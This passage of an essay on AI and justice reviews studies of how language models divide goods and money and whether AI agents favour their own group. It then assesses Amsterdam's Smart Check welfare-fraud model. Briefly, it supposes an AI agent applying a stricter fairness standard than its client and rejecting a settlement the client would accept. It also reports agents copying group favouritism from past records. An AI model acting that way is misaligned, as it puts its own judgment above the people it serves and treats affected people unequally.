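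Another problem involved three people, three goods and five units of money. If each person gets a different good, their shares can be worth 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person makes each share worth 45. But the third person values the first person's good at 50, so she envies the first person unless she gets the money. Fifty-five percent of human respondents chose the equal division and 13 percent chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose the equal division 8 percent of the time and Gemini 2 percent, while Claude and Llama never chose it.

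GPT-4o and Claude behaved very differently when they could pick from a menu of four or five divisions. GPT-4o picked the equal division more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it.

Hosseini and Khanna found that when models wrote their own division, they often went through the goods one by one, giving each to someone who valued it highly. This seldom produces equal shares. Even when the instructions told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o succeeded only about 17 percent of the time, and the others did worse. So GPT-4o and Claude probably missed the equal divisions because they searched badly, and the divisions they wrote are poor evidence of which rule they would follow if they could see all the options.

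Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested the same versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on tens of thousands of problems, most of them randomly generated. When asked to be fair, the models reached 92 to 94 percent of the greatest possible total on average. They did much worse on a weakened form of envy-freeness, which allows envy if ignoring one item in the other person's share would remove it. On a scale where 100 percent means full compliance, they averaged between 17 and 36 percent. An algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's gains, as the Nash bargaining solution does, scored 100 percent on this scale and still reached 86 percent of the greatest possible total.

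The prompt told the models not to write out any reasoning, so poor search could also explain some of this, but not all of it. When Cookson and colleagues described the same standard as a mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or the allocation of goods, GPT-4o and Gemini followed it even where it conflicted sharply with the total. Apparently the word "fair" made these models give weight to the total, even when the prompt defined the standard.

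### Judging one's own share

In *Fair Like Us?* (September 2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues audited models by putting them in the position of someone receiving a share, using a newer set of problems that 150 people had already answered. In each problem, four pirates divide ten pieces of treasure. One pirate might value the whole treasure at $236, receive a trophy and a jacket worth $73, and have to say whether that share is acceptable. Each model answered the same ten questions as each person, for a total of about 1,500 answers per model.

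The main comparison covered seven models, from the small Phi-4 to GPT-5.6 Terra. Phi-4 agreed most often with the person it was paired with, at 67 percent, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 55 percent for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are low, since a coin toss would match about half the answers to a yes-or-no question. However, no model could match everyone when people disagree among themselves. Stronger reasoning didn't reliably increase agreement. Agreement was highest for clearly tiny or clearly huge shares, where people also agreed most with one another.

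Han and colleagues conclude that models apply a stricter standard than people do, but the gap depends heavily on the question. Some participants said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they would keep it or swap with another pirate. The researchers counted keeping a share as judging it fair.

| | Judged fair when asked if acceptable | Judged fair when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
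| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

Most people seem to distinguish a share they can accept from the best share they could get. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same answers when asked about each, as if a share were unacceptable whenever a better one existed. If people had only been offered swaps, these two models' answers would have looked almost the same as theirs.

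The audit supports part of the earlier account. Models accepted envy-free shares almost every time, more often than people did, and accepted weaker guarantees less often. Every model made mutually beneficial swaps more than 80 percent of the time, while people made them less than half the time. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, but a substantial share of people did. Han and colleagues attribute these swaps to concern for others, but carelessness may explain some of them, since the same people passed up many swaps that would have helped both sides.

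The audit doesn't test equitability, so it can't show whether newer models still avoid equal outcomes when they divide goods between other people. It does show a practical risk of strict standards. As with Ida and Joel, there may be no envy-free way to hand out everything. An AI agent that insisted on one while negotiating an inheritance could reject a settlement its client would gladly have accepted.

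### Equality or the greatest total?

Money is easier to divide than desks and bicycles, because a model doesn't have to search for an equal split. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested models with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum and the other has no say. Most of the open models offered close to half, and their choices implied a stronger dislike of inequality than experiments usually find in people. But when the researchers disguised the task, for example as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves.

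Results from other tests with money are less consistent. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026) describes models playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Some models behaved like people, some kept as much as they could, and some gave away considerably more than half. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), none of the models matched human giving in the dictator game.

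Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, worked backwards from choices to the weights that would best explain them. Leaving out a term for the environment, their formula for the value of an outcome is

m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y|,

where X is what the model receives and Y is what its partner receives. The weight m is for money, a is the part of that weight that goes to the partner, and e is the penalty for a gap between them. Suppose the options are 10 for the model and 2 for the partner, or 6 and 5. With m = 1, a = 0.5 and e = 0, the first option scores 6 and the second 5.5, so the model should choose the first. With m and e both at 0.5, they score −1 and 2.25, and it should choose the second.

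For all three models tested, e was close to zero. In one-off choices, a was about a half, so the models gave both players' money equal weight and mostly tried to maximize the total. In games where players could contribute to a shared fund or draw on a shared resource, a fell to nearly zero and the models acted in their own interest. A questionnaire about a model's values may therefore poorly predict what it will do as an agent.

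These results are hard to reconcile with Cook and colleagues' finding of strong inequality aversion. Perhaps models favour equality when it doesn't reduce the total, as when they split a fixed sum. However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 often picked equal divisions from the menu even when these wasted something. The two 2026 studies also tested different models, which alone may explain the disagreement.

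Newer models seem better at following a stated rule. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about equality, the average estimate of e from the games was 0.98 out of 1. The 2024 models mostly failed when told to minimise inequality, though they had the harder task of allocating indivisible goods.

Models have also allocated goods among a whole group. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models hand out tasks to twelve smaller models of varying ability, treating each task as a job opportunity. The researchers multiplied a measure of how equally the tasks were spread by the return on the tasks' cost, and concluded that most models were strongly utilitarian.

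Their own figures cast doubt on this. A simple rule that favoured the best performers earned a return of 122, while no model earned more than 70. Handing out tasks at random got a better combined score than 15 of the 20 models, and giving each task to whoever had received the fewest beat all 20. Most models produced a lot of inequality without the efficiency that is supposed to justify it. One reason may be that they could see only the previous three rounds of a simulation that lasted about 100.

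### Favouritism between groups of agents

Companies increasingly run many AI agents together, so it matters whether agents favour their own group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Over ten rounds, each agent repeatedly divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested the agents separately, with and without a record of those rounds. In one version of the test, the agents had to give all the points away, and in the other they could keep some.

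The table shows how many more points agents gave to their own group than to the other. The last column shows how much more they favoured their own group when they could see the record.

| Model | Group label only, nothing to keep | Group label only, could keep points | Added by the record, could keep points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
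| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Earlier studies had reported strong favouritism from group labels alone, but they used only tasks where the agent lost nothing by giving. When agents could keep points, most of that effect disappeared, and what they had seen their group do mattered more. Chen confirmed this by writing the records of group behaviour himself. Favouritism fell to almost nothing when the record showed both groups sharing equally, and all fifteen OpenAI models tested favoured the other group when the record showed their own group doing so.

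The newest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly split the points evenly, a clear improvement on their predecessors. But Astra still responded strongly to a record that Chen had written to show two polarised groups. So if an agency gave its AI agents a file of past awards in which staff had favoured applicants from their own district, the agents might do the same without being told to.

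### From puzzles to a benefits office

These tests measure only distributive choices, not procedure or recognition, and only a narrow set of distributive choices. The fair division problems state exactly what each item is worth to each person, and nobody in them is ill, has worked harder or has suffered past discrimination. Like the four training designs, they give a theorist of desert or entitlement too little information to judge what is just.

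The answers also depend on wording. Han and colleagues found that models approved fewer shares when the question used "fair" instead of "acceptable". In Chen's experiment, rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of the record on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to roughly zero. An agency can therefore learn little from a result on one prompt about how the model will behave with the agency's own forms and instructions.

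Matching people's choices would not make a model just either. In several of the 2007 problems, many people chose equal shares even though another division would have given someone more without giving anyone less. People who judge their own share may also be biased in their own favour. The answers in the newer set came mostly from the United States and Canada, and when Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 on them, it learned to repeat the most common answer, whether or not the share was fair. Human answers are useful evidence of what people would accept, but Weidinger and colleagues' experiments suggest that the same people might answer differently behind a veil of ignorance.

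### Guidance from OpenAI

Developers could tell their models which distributive rule to follow. The overview of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, sets broader goals, such as empowering users and preventing serious harm. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier revision changed the rules on fairness and kindness so that models should show and uphold these values rather than encourage them. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, a list that doesn't include distributive justice.

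This is partly deliberate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that models shouldn't pursue it on their own initiative. They should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, because otherwise the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is reasonable for a company whose customers disagree about justice. It leaves the choice of rule to whoever deploys the model, but a benefits agency that only tells the model to be fair hasn't chosen one.

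The agency would do better to state its rule as a formula, as Cookson and colleagues also recommend. An ordinary program can then often calculate the division more reliably than a language model. The model could instead help turn claimants' letters into the facts the program needs, and claimants could check those facts before the agency decides.

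## One welfare model judged by each conception

Benefits agencies also use software to choose which claimants to check. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to do this, tried hard to make it fair, and dropped it in November 2023 after a pilot. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the model's code and ran their tests on real applications. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published the results in 2025.

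### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators. They may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced. The investigation can delay her payments. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

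The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so investigators would investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, since people who receive too much have to pay it back.

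The model scored each application on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that adds up a contribution from each input, so staff could see why a score was high. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. This data was weak because investigators' judgements had been partly subjective, and because over half of the cases counted as worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

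### The bias tests and the pilot

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
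| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted every group to carry the same burden of wrongful investigations. That measure understated the gap among people whose applications were in order. In that group, non-Dutch applicants were about 70 percent more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, but the second row shows a gap of only about 30 percent because it also counts people who did need investigating.

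The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested its caseworkers too, which few agencies do, and found them biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western files and 40 of 100 Western files contained serious errors. By giving some files more weight than others, developers can make the weighted rate 50 in 100 for both groups, so the model learns less from traits that happen to be common among non-Western applicants. Reweighting removed most of the gap by nationality, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew, and nobody tried to correct the bias against men.

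The model scored about 1,600 applications in the 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, but the investigators found a real problem barely more often. A higher cut-off score would have reduced the number of flags. Nobody has a good explanation for why the bias reversed.

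The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model seemed to outperform the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its underlying figures, so its account of performance seems more reliable. But "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time.

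Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications.

### Distributive justice: who gained and who paid

Nearly everyone who applies for welfare is poor, so by Rawls's measure applicants as a group are close to the least advantaged people in the city. The difference principle therefore gives more weight to how applicants fared under Smart Check compared with other arrangements than to how women fared compared with men.

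According to Lighthouse Reports' figures, more people whose applications were in order faced an investigation. This counts against the model but may not be decisive, because more investigations with the same success rate also find more real errors. Someone whose error goes unnoticed may later owe money she has already spent, and she could easily end up worse off than a person who had to show her bank statements for no reason. The city's best distributive argument was therefore that it hoped to prevent such debts. A three-month count of flags can't support that argument, and the city would have had to follow people for a year or two after they applied.

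Strict equality doesn't favour the caseworkers either, since their mistakes also fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The model showed no improvement, but that doesn't establish that it made things worse.

The comparison also leaves out people who never applied. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but weren't claiming it. Some of them are probably poorer than anyone Smart Check scored. A city applying maximin would have compared building the model with spending the same €535,000 to find these residents.

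### Procedural justice: what an applicant could find out and contest

Smart Check did best on procedure. Its scores came with reasons that staff could read, unlike a caseworker's hunch. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city published before the pilot, described the kinds of data the model used and the sequence of human checks. One enforcement officer would decide whether a flag was justified, another would investigate, and someone in a different department would decide on the benefit.

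Accounts differ on how far the pilot followed this plan. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, while the Pulitzer Center writes that a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model.

A public register also doesn't tell a woman under investigation that a score led to it. A motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, called on the government to make sure people always learn when an agency has used automated risk selection on them. In its letter to the Tweede Kamer, however, the government allows agencies to withhold risk indicators that cheats could exploit, if the agencies can justify the exception.

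The more serious gap is in appeals. An applicant can appeal if the city refuses her money. But if investigators search her finances, find nothing and approve the benefit, she has no refusal to appeal, even though the investigation itself harmed her. No step in the register let her answer questions before the investigation began, though a phone call asking why she had three addresses in a year might have made it unnecessary.

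### Recognition: applicants as suspects

Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, pointed out that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and called using the algorithm "disproportionate". A recognition theorist would say that the city was treating people who asked for help as possible cheats, and that its good intentions don't excuse this.

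The city came close to agreeing in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from 2024. In it, Groot Wassink wrote that social security had become too focused on distrust and control. He wanted staff to treat an application as a request for help, and to stop calling people fraudsters over small mistakes. National law makes this difficult because it counts every failure to report a relevant change as fraud.

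The same letter contains some evidence on the other side. In surveys about welfare applications, between 81 and 93 percent of respondents gave satisfactory scores for friendliness, respect and trust in the city. These scores deserve some weight, although people who feel like suspects may be less willing to fill in the city's questionnaire. The complaint figures are less useful because the complaints team doesn't sort complaints by type. The city received 301 complaints from 2021 to 2023 about how staff treated people, and since 2020 only four complaints had mentioned discrimination in the subject line.

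Suspicion of welfare applicants probably predates Smart Check. Caseworkers already read every application for irregularities, and until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home. The model fails Fraser's test of participatory parity mainly because it was a new tool for a practice that already failed that test, and dropping the model left the practice in place.

### Relational equality: who could say no

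The Participation Council heard about Smart Check in late 2021 and told the city in March 2022 to stop. The city removed some inputs the council had objected to, such as age, and carried on. In Wielinga and Buijsman's terms, recipients influenced the design but had no control over governance. Individual applicants had no choice either, because the city ran every application through the model during the pilot and nobody can apply for welfare elsewhere.

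Recipients got the outcome they had asked for when Amsterdam's elected politicians ended the project, but the recipients had no power to bring it about. Even city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month the city had set for its start, after years of work. The alderman stopped it over the bias results, and the council endorsed his decision the following April.

Later events make the relational verdict harsher. In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council, saying the system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) gives no further detail). A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor. The city executive must explicitly weigh the new council's advice, but it also appoints the members, and nobody who sat on the old council may join. The stated reason, to give other people a turn, is a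 normal one for term limits, but the rule also excludes the members who had learned how to question an algorithm. The new council was originally meant to consist entirely of welfare clients and representatives of their organisations. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) now guarantees them only six of up to twelve seats.

### Where the verdicts conflict

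None of the four conceptions supports keeping Smart Check as it was in the pilot. They differ much more on what the city should have done instead.

Going back to caseworkers satisfies the recipients who wanted the project stopped, but it gives up the readable reasons and keeps a process the city itself found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this return "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always thought so. A veto over the model alone would not have changed that discrimination. If recipients get a veto, it should probably cover the caseworkers' instructions too.

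Equalising burdens can conflict with helping the worst-off group. Suppose that in every 1,000 applications, half of them from women, caseworkers wrongly flag 20 women and 16 men, and an improved model would wrongly flag 12 women and 6 men. Maximin favours the model because it would wrongly flag fewer women, who are the worst-off group. An auditor who wanted equal burdens would reject it because women would be twice as likely as men to be wrongly flagged.

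The city could also have picked people at random, which treats them as equals because it marks nobody as a likely cheat. But random checks would lead to many more pointless investigations. If 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, checking 70 people at random would find about two cheats and disturb 68 others. Publishing the exact weight of every input would improve the procedure, but it might also help dishonest applicants avoid detection, which would leave less money for everyone else.

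De Zwart's proposal to look for people who are missing out seems to do well on all four counts, but a national scheme suggests how it could go wrong. The Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that colleagues who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes, and that the agency still hasn't registered the algorithm. The government had earlier wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in the same benefits system. Anyone who builds a model to offer help should keep its records away from the fraud department, and ideally the law would require this.

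### Three ways to combine the conceptions

A city that accepts all four conceptions needs a way to decide when they conflict. It could rank them, set a minimum for each, or look for a single standard that covers them all.

Rawls gave the basic liberties strict priority, so on his ordering the city should have settled the council's complaint about fundamental rights before testing for bias. As *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts, a court in The Hague had already ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the European Convention on Human Rights. If Smart Check also invaded privacy without good enough reason, the city should have stopped in 2022, whatever it stood to save.

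If the model passed that test, the advice would depend on how the other conceptions were ranked. If procedure ranked above distribution, the city should prefer Smart Check to its caseworkers because the scores came with reasons, even if using it meant investigating far more people. If relational equality came first, the city should obey the council. A strict ranking lets the smallest gain on one conception outweigh any loss on a lower one, and it's hard to believe that slightly better explanations could justify an unlimited number of home visits.

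The city could instead have set a minimum threshold for each conception before the pilot. For example, it could have required that no group face more wrongful investigations than under the caseworkers, that applicants be able to answer questions before an investigation, that nobody be called a fraudster over a mistake, and that a body chosen by recipients consent to the pilot. The city would then have had to get that consent before starting the pilot, and to stop the pilot once wrongful investigations rose.

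The city applied something like a threshold, but only for discrimination, and it demanded certainty. A pilot of 1,600 applications could not provide that, and the city never held its caseworkers to the same standard. Under reasonable thresholds, both the model and the caseworkers would fail. The city can't stop checking applications, so it would also need a rule for choosing between options that fail, such as taking the one that comes closest to passing and setting a date for fixing it.

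**Participatory parity.** Fraser's standard is whether the whole arrangement lets welfare recipients deal with officials and other citizens as peers. Applying it would have led the city to question the investigations themselves before asking who should select people for them. The city would then have had to answer the council's objections in public and change how caseworkers treat people, whether or not it kept the model. This standard fits the recipients' own complaints best, since they also talked about the cost of living, constant paperwork and distrust. It wouldn't have given recipients a veto, because on Fraser's view their claims also have to stand up in public debate. It also wouldn't have settled which process the city should use in the meantime if both fell short.

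Thresholds seem the most practical standard for a city, as long as the old process has to meet them too. Fraser's standard is better suited to deciding what the thresholds should be, which the city should do with recipients before anyone writes code.

### An evaluation sheet

An assessor needs records of what happened to people at each stage, because a flag that staff cancel within the hour does much less harm than one that leads to a home visit. *Applied and Filtered*, a useful example, audits a working public employment system using five years of real decisions and compares groups at different stages of recruitment and over time.

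Privacy law may keep such records from outsiders. In Amsterdam, the journalists wrote the tests, officials ran them, and the journalists received only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that its reporters know of. It depends on trusting the officials, who could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. An official assessor with a legal right to see the files would be in a stronger position.

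The assessor should fill in the sheet twice, once for the new system and once for the process it would replace. She should also work out in advance how many cases a pilot must include to detect a gap large enough to matter.

| Conception | Evidence to request | Finding that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Wrongful investigations, delayed payments and later debts, by group and income, under the new system, the old process and at least one other use of the money | The poorest applicants do worse than under an available alternative, or the agency can't say how they do |
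| Procedural | The letters applicants receive, the reasons staff see, how often staff overrule a flag, and what happens to objections | An applicant can't learn why the agency selected her, or can't answer before she suffers the harm |
| Recognition | The labels and scripts staff use, how the agency separates mistakes from fraud, and interviews with people it investigated and cleared | The agency treats applicants as suspects without evidence about them, or punishes honest mistakes as fraud |
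| Relational | Who can start, change or stop the system, who appoints the recipients' representatives, and what the agency did with their advice | The agency can override or replace the representatives without giving reasons that it has to defend to someone independent |
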